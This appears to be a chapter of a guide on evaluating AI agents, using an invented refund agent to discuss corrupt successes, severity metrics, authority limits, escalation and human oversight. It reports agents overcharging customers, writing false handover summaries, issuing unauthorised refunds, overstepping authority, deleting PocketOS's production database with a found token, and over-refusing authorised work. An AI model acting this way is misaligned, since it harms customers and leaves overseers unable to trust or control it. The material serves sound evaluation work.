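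In one airline run, a customer wanted to upgrade from basic economy to economy. Mistral-Large-3 quoted a price difference of $69 without looking up the new fare, and the customer agreed to pay that from a gift card. The model changed the booking, and the system charged $209. The benchmark passed the run because the final database had the right cabin, passenger and bags. It did not compare the charge with the price the customer had accepted.

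The paper overstates parts of this case. It claims that the customer left believing the upgrade had cost $69, but the agent's next message gave the $209 charge. It also counts the agent's figure of $131 for the original price as invented, because the records showed a payment of $161. But $131 is the new fare of $340 minus the $209 charge, so it may well have been the old fare without extras. The agent still spent $140 more than the customer had agreed to, which is the serious fault. Software could prevent this if the customer confirmed the price on a form and the payment tool blocked any higher charge.

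Another corrupt success involved a false handover summary. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member, and GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership. It still described the customer as a Gold member in its summary when it transferred the case to a member of staff. The run passed because the database was unchanged, but a staff member who trusted the summary could have paid compensation that the customer wasn't due.

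### How far to trust the 27% to 78%

GPT-5 was the judge in the study and also one of the three models tested. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that it had flagged and confirmed about 95% of the flags. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's corrupt share on airline tasks only from 27% to 25%. But that review covered only flagged runs, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed or whether GPT-5 judged its own runs more leniently.

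The six checks ignore severity, which is a bigger problem for anyone deciding on deployment. An unnecessary transfer to a colleague disqualifies a run just as a $140 overcharge does. Some failures also came from the test itself. In one run, the simulated customer confirmed a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, which left GPT-5 no chance to make the booking. All three models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

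Newer evidence shows how much the result depends on what evaluators check. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) used software to check written rules on airline tasks from tau-bench's successor. When a filter blocked forbidden actions, only 1 of 152 successes broke a rule, compared with 10 of 189 without the filter. Another small model with no filter broke a rule in 17 of 98 successes. The lower rates make sense because a forbidden change to the database usually also fails the task, so few successes contain one. Cao and colleagues also counted false statements, which do not change the database.

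On a different benchmark, AgentDojo, the same paper found violations in 71 of 570 successful runs. In 26 of those, the user had asked for the forbidden action. The agent could not have completed the task without breaking the rule, so these cases show a conflict between instructions more than carelessness. A company that reports a corrupt-success rate should therefore publish the list of rules behind it and give separate figures for wrong actions and wrong statements.

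### Recovering from errors

An agent can recover from an error by doing something the user didn't approve. In two of the airline runs Cao and colleagues describe, a customer asked Kimi-K2-Thinking to put a refund on a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and the agent put the money on a gift card without asking, $2,580 in one case and $414 in the other. Both runs passed because the benchmark's answer key happened to use the gift card. The robustness score from the previous section would also count them as successful recoveries, since it compares only accuracy with and without faults.

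A better measure is

recovery rate = errors the agent handled properly / errors it encountered

Handling an error properly means checking what has already happened before trying again, and asking the customer before changing anything they agreed to. Errors may be too rare in a pilot to give a useful estimate, so the retailer can cause them on purpose in a copy of its systems. These errors should include some time-outs where the payment went through and some where it didn't. Otherwise an agent that always pays again, or one that never does, could get a perfect score.

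### Why average severity misleads

Rabanser and colleagues combine the frequency and severity of violations in one figure:

risk = violation rate × mean severity of the violations

The violation rate is the share of tasks with at least one violation. Each of those tasks is weighted by its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of agent measures, lists the same formula. The formula follows the logic of expected loss and works well when violations differ little in severity.

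Suppose the retailer tests two more refund agents on 1,000 cases each. Agent G leaves the order number out of ten emails. Agent H twice sends the entire customer database to a stranger.

| | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10, low severity | 2, catastrophic |
| Violation rate | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Mean severity | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Risk | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |

By this measure Agent H is safer, which is absurd. The immediate cause is the weights, which count one leaked database as only as bad as four missing order numbers. If the retailer instead weighted each failure by its cost, at $5 for a missing order number and $200,000 for a leak, the expected cost per case would be 5 cents for Agent G and $400 for Agent H.

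Measuring harm in money gives the right ranking here, but nobody knows what a leak will cost until after it happens, and a small company that could absorb 40,000 losses of $5 over several years might not survive one loss of $200,000. Mean severity is an even worse measure on its own. If Agent H also left the order number out of 50 emails in other cases, its mean severity would fall from 1.0 to 0.28 even though its behaviour had become worse.

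Severe events therefore need a separate count and limit that good results elsewhere can't offset. The retailer might stop the launch if testing reveals a single leak of customer data, but allow missing order numbers in up to 2% of emails. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, but their risk figure has the same problem on a smaller scale. A count of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, and how much testing a limit requires is a separate statistical question.

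Combining safety and task success in one score can hide a problem in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether its models complete tasks without overwriting users' work. The score for avoiding overwrites fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the score for both avoiding overwrites and completing the task correctly stayed at 0.44. A week after the card's date, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained "a handful" of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Sottiaux, the model had deleted the user's home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary folder, mostly when people gave it full access without a sandbox.

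The five-point drop did not predict that particular fault, and the test's rates don't apply to ordinary use because its tasks were deliberately difficult. But the drop was a sign of trouble that did not show in the combined score. OpenAI saw another sign when it simulated real use, graded the actions by severity, and found more serious ones than with GPT-5.5. The problem may have eased since then, as OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

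### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Both PocketOS and its hosting provider, Railway, have published accounts. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its credentials didn't work. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The single command it sent to Railway took nine seconds and deleted the live data and the backups stored with it.

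The latest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered the data from separate disaster backups, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the company's blog.

Checking which actions could be undone would have given the clearest warning. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token could delete anything in the account. A deletion made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while the same command sent directly by software took effect immediately. Someone who had listed what the agent could reach, and how long each action could be undone, would have found both problems without running the agent. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token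 could do. A practice restoration would also have shown that the backup was old.

Near misses might also have given warning. An agent that picks up credentials from unrelated files, or deletes things without checking which system they belong to, may do so many times before it causes harm. Neither company has published the agent's earlier trajectories, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened here.

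Measuring task success would not have helped, since Crane had chosen one of the strongest models available. The count of past catastrophes would probably have been zero until the day of the incident. Testing didn't prevent the incident either. Railway's chief executive replied to Crane, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, which works through a fixed set of tools, but Cursor's agent bypassed those tools and used an older interface.

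Crane relies heavily on the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. If those rules match the ones PocketOS had written, the confession is good evidence that they were in the agent's instructions. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

The rules did little to stop the agent, as with Replit's assistant, which wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). So when the retailer lists what its refund agent can do, it should include anything that only a written instruction forbids. It should also redo the list when a supplier changes its software. For example, Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours however the command arrives, so the same mistake by the same agent would be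 reversible.

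## Does the agent stay within its authority and ask when it should?

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to suggest which work emails she could delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already deleted several of the emails. They were only promotions, so she lost nothing. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that an agent can exceed its authority without doing any harm. A count of harmful actions would miss this, and the next email the agent deletes might matter. Evaluators therefore have to check separately whether the agent made a decision that belonged to someone else.

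### Limits that can be tested

A limit is testable if two people who read the same trajectory would agree on whether the agent kept to it. "Pay reasonable refunds" is too vague to test this way, but even software can check "Pay at most $100 per order, counting earlier refunds on that order."

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls the set of actions that an agent may take alone its "delegation envelope". The paper suggests writing down what the task is, what evidence the agent may rely on, which steps and tools it may use, and who has the authority to approve what. In the paper's example, an agent that rebooks business trips may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, and the fare rises by no more than $200. The agent must use flight data less than 15 minutes old, and it must pass international trips to a person. The paper reports no experiments,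 but its format is easy to apply to refunds.

| Type of limit | Rule for the invented refund agent | Test case |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Refund only to the original payment method | A customer wants the money on a friend's card |
| Spending cap | Pay at most $100 per order in total | A $60 claim on an order that has already had a $60 refund |
| Evidence required | Open the order record and a photo before paying | The photo file is damaged |
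| When to ask | Ask staff if the claim is over the cap, or if the photo contradicts the customer | A $180 claim for a faulty coffee machine |
| When to stop | Stop if the customer fails the identity check | A caller knows the order number but not the name on the order |

The cap covers the whole order so that the agent can't get around it by splitting the payment. Armesto and Kolb give another example of steps that are allowed separately but not together. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same payment.

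Tests should include cases just inside and just outside each limit, such as claims for $99 and $101. Otherwise an agent that asks about everything would pass.

### Acting, asking and refusing

Suppose the retailer tests the refund agent on 1,000 requests, and experienced staff decide beforehand what it should do with each. The agent acts when it decides a request on its own, whether it pays or denies the claim. It refuses when it declines to do something it must never do, such as giving out another customer's address.

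| What the agent should have done | It acted | It asked | It refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 700 | 80 | 20 | 800 |
| Ask | 30 | 115 | 5 | 150 |
| Refuse | 10 | 5 | 35 | 50 |

Overreach means acting when the agent should have asked or refused:

overreach rate = (30 + 10) / (150 + 50) = 20%

Missed escalation means not asking when it should have asked:

missed escalation rate = (30 + 5) / 150 = 23%

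Needless escalation means asking when it should have acted or refused:

needless escalation rate = (80 + 5) / (800 + 50) = 10%

The 30 cases in which the agent acted instead of asking count towards both overreach and missed escalation, so the retailer shouldn't add the rates together. It should also count the 20 wrongful refusals separately, since none of the three rates includes them.

The agent overstepped its authority in 40 cases, which is 20% of the requests where overreach was possible and 4% of all requests. The 20% rate is better for judging how the agent behaves at the limits of its authority. A team planning for a month with 20,000 similar requests would do better to use the 4% rate, which implies about 800 cases.

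An agent should get credit for asking only if it asks before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found agents that cancelled a customer's flight, discovered they could not book a suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem. A grader that read only the final message might give these agents credit for stopping.

### Why coverage belongs beside the error rates

The agent asked about 200 of the 1,000 requests, so its coverage, the share of cases it completes without human review, is 80%. No single figure is enough, as three very simple agents show.

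| Agent | Overreach | Missed escalation | Needless escalation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented refund agent | 20% | 23% | 10% | 80% |
| Always acts | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always asks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The agent that always asks never overreaches, but it saves nobody any work. The agent that always refuses also never overreaches, and it has full coverage, so you can tell it is useless only from its missed escalations and 800 wrongful refusals. An agent can also raise its coverage by deciding cases it should have asked about. The refund agent did this in 35 cases, and its coverage would have been 76.5% if it had asked about them.

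Models that are equally good at avoiding forbidden actions can differ in how much authorised work they complete. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that looked routine but required a forbidden action with matching tasks that looked risky but were fully authorised. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. Kimi K3 was just as safe and completed 58.7%. A company that measured only safety would have missed this difference, though some of the incomplete tasks may be ordinary failures rather than excessive caution.

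*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) also found too much caution. It described 106 workplace decisions to models in 30 configurations and asked whether an agent should proceed or wait for a person. The models held back authorised work 28.1% of the time and approved work that should have waited only 1.0% of the time. In one case, based on the controversy over Apple Card credit limits, all 30 configurations held back an increase in a customer's limit even though signed fairness checks had cleared it. The prompt may have encouraged this caution, because it instructed models to ask about external, sensitive or costly actions, which include a lot of authorised work.

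### How sure should an agent be before it acts alone?

The refund agent must ask staff about a $180 claim, however sure it is, because the claim is outside its limits. Within those limits, it should ask when a staff review would cost less than the mistakes the review would probably prevent.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, turn this into a threshold. If the agent has a chance p of being right, the expected cost of acting alone is (1 − p) × error cost, while asking costs one review. Acting is cheaper when

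(1 − p) × error cost < review cost

which rearranges to

p > 1 − review cost / error cost

If a review costs the retailer $5 and a wrong payment costs $100, the threshold for paying without a review is 1 − 5/100 = 95%. In the earlier example, paying a claim that was 90% likely to be genuine was cheaper than refusing it. But paying that claim has an expected cost of $10, so the agent should ask for a $5 review instead. At 97%, the expected cost of paying is $3, so the agent should pay.

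A different threshold applies to refusals. If a wrong refusal costs the retailer $20, the agent needs to be only 75% sure before it refuses a claim without asking. The threshold is higher if the retailer also counts the customer's loss.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's confidence is calibrated. An agent that overstates its chances by ten points would pay when the true chance was just over 85%, at an expected cost of almost $15 to avoid a $5 review.
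- The reviewer is always right. If reviewers decide 3% of cases wrongly, and each mistake also costs $100, asking really costs $8 and the threshold falls to 92%.
- The retailer knows both costs, and they are the same in every case. If customers dislike waiting for an answer, the review cost should include that.
- A correct action costs nothing.

Because the threshold is an average, it is a poor guide to rare disasters. The retailer should either forbid actions that could cause one or always require approval for them.

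### Do models follow such a threshold?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth set, on moral dilemmas, was a secondary check. Each model usually received a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that 91% of applicants with a high credit score got their loan. It made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or ask a person.

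Every model asked less often when the hint implied higher accuracy, but the accuracy at which a model would ask half the time varied greatly. This implicit threshold was an estimated 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was over 100%, which means the fitted line predicted they would ask more than half the time even at 100% accuracy.

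None of these thresholds was wrong, because the basic prompt didn't mention costs. But they show that a company can't assume a model's default threshold will be sensible, or that a new model will behave like the old one. After a switch from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini, an agent with the same instructions could ask staff far fewer questions.

The study also estimated the models' assessment of their own accuracy by removing the hint and measuring how often they asked. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Some errors cancelled out in the averages. GPT-5-mini's estimated self-assessment averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of comment.

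The researchers then told two models that an error was four times as bad as a review, so a model should act without asking only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also tested the models with more time to reason. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and asking, given that ratio.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
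| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation helped even more. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on film preferences, which were not in its training. But the hint had supplied the accuracy figure, so the model only had to copy it and do the calculation. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

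The retailer's software could therefore do the arithmetic without any training. Estimating the chance that the agent is right is harder, but the retailer can use past claims to correct the agent's stated confidence.

### How often agents overstep

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority, which they expanded into 286 tasks in areas from travel to healthcare. Each task comes with a list of actions that would exceed the user's instruction. In one task, the agent may read a forum to diagnose a software error but may not post from the user's account. The agent can always finish the task without taking any of the listed actions, but nothing blocks it from taking them. If the agent asks a question, a simulated user answers.

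Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three scaffolds, for a total of 6,864 runs. They exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across configurations. The rate was almost the same in runs that completed the task (19.1%), and higher reasoning effort made no overall difference.

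Agents overstepped their authority more often under ordinary pressure than under deliberate attack. In 87 pairs of otherwise similar tasks, they did so in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% of runs where someone had planted malicious text for them to read. Ordinary pressure includes a forbidden shortcut that is quicker than the permitted route, an urgent item next to the assigned one, and a person without authority who calls the action reasonable. A retailer that tested its refund agent only against attacks would miss the overreach that ordinary pressure can cause, such as when a customer says "the shop always does this."

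Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, since agents may ask more when the boundary is easier to see. The simulated user also refused every forbidden action the agent proposed, which a busy manager might not do.

Every task is based on a situation in which an agent had already overstepped, so the 23.5% doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The benchmark may miss some overreach because it counts only the actions on its list. Tasks had a five-minute limit, so the results may not apply to agents that work for days. An AI model judged the runs, and a human reviewer agreed with it about overreach in 97 of 100 runs.

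### Judging and acting can give different results

Unlike AuthorizationBench, *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measures needless questions as well as actions that exceed the agent's authority. Its 156 short scenarios cover files, calendars, purchases and similar matters, and each shows an instruction and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models each judged every scenario five times, and the study compared their choices with the majority view of three computer-science students.

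| Model | Acted when the students would not | Did not act when the students would |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

These models look far less cautious than those in *SteerBench-Work*, probably mainly because *SteerBench-Work* included clear evidence that the authorised actions were safe to approve, while DelegationBench left the user's wishes open to interpretation. The retailer therefore can't predict from published results whether its own agent will ask too much or too little.

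These benchmarks may not show which model is more careful. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models most willing to act in DelegationBench, but it had the lowest overreach of the four models in AuthorizationBench. The benchmarks used different tasks, and models give a judgement in DelegationBench's main test but have to do the work in AuthorizationBench.

Pochampally tested that difference by giving the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools. All ten asked less often than they had when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 32.5% to 20.0%. The cause is unclear, because the task version also did not show the proposed action or mention permission. Still, the retailer should test its agent in a working copy of its systems rather than ask it what it would do.

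Agreement with people can also be misleading, because a high score doesn't require good judgement. To show this, Pochampally wrote a simple rule after seeing the scenarios. The rule looked for certain words, and it agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. In 48 pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in one respect, such as whether the agent would move a file to the bin or delete it permanently, the rule's answer changed in only nine pairs (19%), while the models responded to the change in 46% to 71%. The retailer can write similar pairs, such as two claims that are identical except that one is for an order that has already had a refund.

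### Small tests in regulated finance

In regulated work, answering a question that should have gone to a person can lead to a fine. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) presents RegLLM, software for testing agents that answer questions about the rules of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Each question is labelled by whether the agent should pass it to a qualified person, as it should with requests for a legal opinion or a guaranteed result. RegLLM measures how many of the questions that need a person the agent passes on, and how many of its escalations were necessary. If an answer cites no rule, RegLLM blocks it and escalates the question.

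In a test with 12 questions, these safeguards raised a very basic agent's rate of necessary escalations from 0 to 67% and cut its unsafe actions from 33% to 8%. They had no effect in two later tests with a language model, because the model cited a rule every time it answered. A citation is easy to check, but it doesn't show that the agent was competent to answer.

The two later tests used the same eight questions, model and settings, but the untrained model made all the necessary escalations in the first test and only half of them in the second. Extra training seemed to make the agent worse in the first test and better in the second. If a quarter of the questions required escalation, as the study's settings imply, only two did, so one different answer would change the rate by 50 percentage points. Sarkar presents this instability as the main finding. The labels are also uncertain, since Sarkar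 wrote them from templates without a compliance expert.

### When nobody has stated the boundary

Measuring any of these rates requires knowing where the agent's authority ends. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list the actions that are off limits, so the agent has to infer them. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes an experiment in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when a sentence in the prompt stated the authorised scope and in 17.1% when that sentence was missing.

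*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied AI models that approve or block a coding agent's actions on the user's behalf. The checkers in three products approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that the benchmark classed as out of scope. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that were not in the user's request or the agent's tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from an experiment, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. It is debatable whether an agent that deleted other people's files exceeded its authority or just failed to guess an unstated rule.

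When the researchers added a sentence stating the scope, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of the same out-of-scope actions, down from 67% to 92% in a repeat of the original test, and also blocked fewer authorised actions. Stronger checking models had brought no such improvement. The agents then redid 128 tasks in each product with the scope stated, and none proposed an out-of-scope action. But the added sentences were always complete because they came from the answer key, and a real manager would probably forget something.

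Some errors remained even with clear rules. Codex's checker approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because they seemed small or reversible. The retailer's rules should therefore require the agent to ask about a claim over the cap even when a mistake would be easy to undo.

People also disagree about where the boundary is. DelegationBench's three annotators were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. When Serdar and Mertayak replaced their own labels with the majority view of three other people, the rate of needless holds rose from 28.1% to 41.1%. In AuthorizationBench, a user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The human reviewer marked this as going too far, but the AI judge did not.

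The retailer should report disputed cases separately, as with expert reviews of decisions. Suppose the refund agent overreached in 40 of the 200 cases where it supposedly had no authority to act, a rate of 20%. If staff disagree about 25 of the 200 cases, including 15 of the 40, the overreach rate on the undisputed cases is 25/175, or 14%.

Written rules can settle many of the disputes. Pochampally found that three models made the right choice at least 97% of the time when a written policy determined the answer, although the cases were synthetic. But no list of rules will cover everything, so the tests should include situations that the rules don't mention. If staff disagree about whether the refund agent may add a $10 voucher to an apology, the agent is right to ask. The manager should then add the answer to the written limits so the agent doesn't have to ask again.

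## How much human oversight does the agent need, and does that oversight work?

Handing a case to a person helps only if that person notices what the agent got wrong. Suppose the invented refund agent decides 80% of requests alone and gets 98% of them right. It sends the harder 20% to staff with a proposed decision, which is right 88% of the time. In 1,000 requests, the agent makes 16 mistakes in the cases it decides alone and 24 in its proposals to staff.

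| Staff review | Proposal errors corrected | Wrong decisions left | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve everything | 0 | 40 | 96.0% |
| Staff catch half the errors | 12 | 28 | 97.2% |
| Staff catch every error | 24 | 16 | 98.4% |

The last column comes from this formula:

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy alone + (1 − coverage) × (proposal accuracy + (1 − proposal accuracy) × catch rate)

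The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that staff notice. At 50%, the result is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × (0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 97.2%. For now, the formula assumes that staff fix every error they notice and never reject a correct proposal.

If the retailer needs 98% accuracy, its staff must catch at least 83% of the wrong proposals. If it needs 99%, even catching all of them would not be enough, because 16 errors never reach staff. The retailer would have to improve the agent or send more cases to staff. Which is cheaper depends partly on what a review costs.

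### Why a falling intervention rate can mislead

Few companies know their reviewers' catch rate. Many track the intervention rate instead, which is the share of cases in which a person corrects, stops or redirects the agent. Software can log it automatically, and a falling rate looks like progress. But if staff reject only wrong proposals,

intervention rate = share of proposals that are wrong × catch rate

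so the rate falls when the agent makes fewer mistakes and also when staff notice fewer of them.

Suppose the refund agent sends staff 4,000 proposals a month, and the intervention rate falls from 9.6% to 4.8%.

| | Wrong proposals | Staff corrected | Errors that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 480 | 384 | 96 |
| After, if the agent improved or the cases got easier | 240 | 192 | 48 |
| After, if staff catch 40% of errors instead of 80% | 480 | 192 | 288 |

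The dashboard shows 4.8% under either explanation, whether the errors that reach customers have halved or tripled. If the cases got easier, that is also a problem, because the errors will return with the next January rush.

People may also have moved their effort to before the agent starts work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who set limits for their agents and drafted plans with them beforehand. A developer who spends an hour on the plan may have little to correct afterwards.

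### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

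Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic suggests that new users check each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and it shows why the approval rate alone could understate how carefully users oversee the agent.

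However, users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had enough help. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks. The study doesn't count the mistakes that users let through, so it can't show whether their oversight worked.

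Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of agent turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. It thinks users give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang".

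The best support for this reading comes from the company's own staff. From August to December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Measuring success as well makes the drop in interventions much easier to interpret. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company's employees are not typical users of its agent.

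Turn lengths are weaker evidence because they show how long people let the agent run, not how well it did. The number of users was also growing quickly, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they disliked, and people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it. Nearly all the work was software, which is easier to test than a refund decision.

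Anthropic also sells the agent, so it gains if customers let the agent do more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft make a similar argument, but both companies also sell AI agents, so their agreement adds little support.

### What people miss

Experiments can measure the catch rate directly because the researchers know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions.

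Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort to check the code.

| What participants did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
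| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects in other ways. The biggest loss came when people checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In the first round of tasks, it averaged 4.30 when they had and 4.12 when they hadn't. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. After participants saw their first-round results, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase. Their confidence hardly changed.

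The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One participant also said they put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

A much larger test found a lower catch rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks and were asked to approve the agent's actions. At one point, the software replaced an ordinary permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

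In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Because most commands are safe, this rate alone is weak evidence of whether people would catch a dangerous one. A test with a planted dangerous command showed that many would approve it. Testers who had seen 50 prompts rejected it only slightly more often than ordinary users reject any prompt (3%), although the two groups aren't strictly comparable.

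The company used this result to promote an automatic check that replaces manual approval. The testers were also not risking their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. But Willison, who writes independently about AI tools, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who approved or rejected each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions. They took about eight seconds per action.

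One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. Many users would welcome that call, so approving it may not have been a mistake. Excluding it, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

Another 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan recruited part of this group later, so the comparison is not fully random, but it suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Participants reported a high sense of control under every arrangement.

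### How practitioners supervise agents

Experienced practitioners describe some of the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions and supervision. Respondents could choose several ways of supervising an agent:

- 69.2% interrupt or redirect it while it works;
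- 52.3% check the result at the end;
- 40.2% let it run with little monitoring.

Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. The last two figures may be too low, since people don't always notice or admit that they have stopped paying attention.

Some of this is sensible, since three-quarters of respondents looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, where a mistake can do more damage. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a real preference. If the refund agent's software raised the agent's spending limit after staff had approved 50 claims in a row, the increase might be based on approvals staff gave because they were tired.

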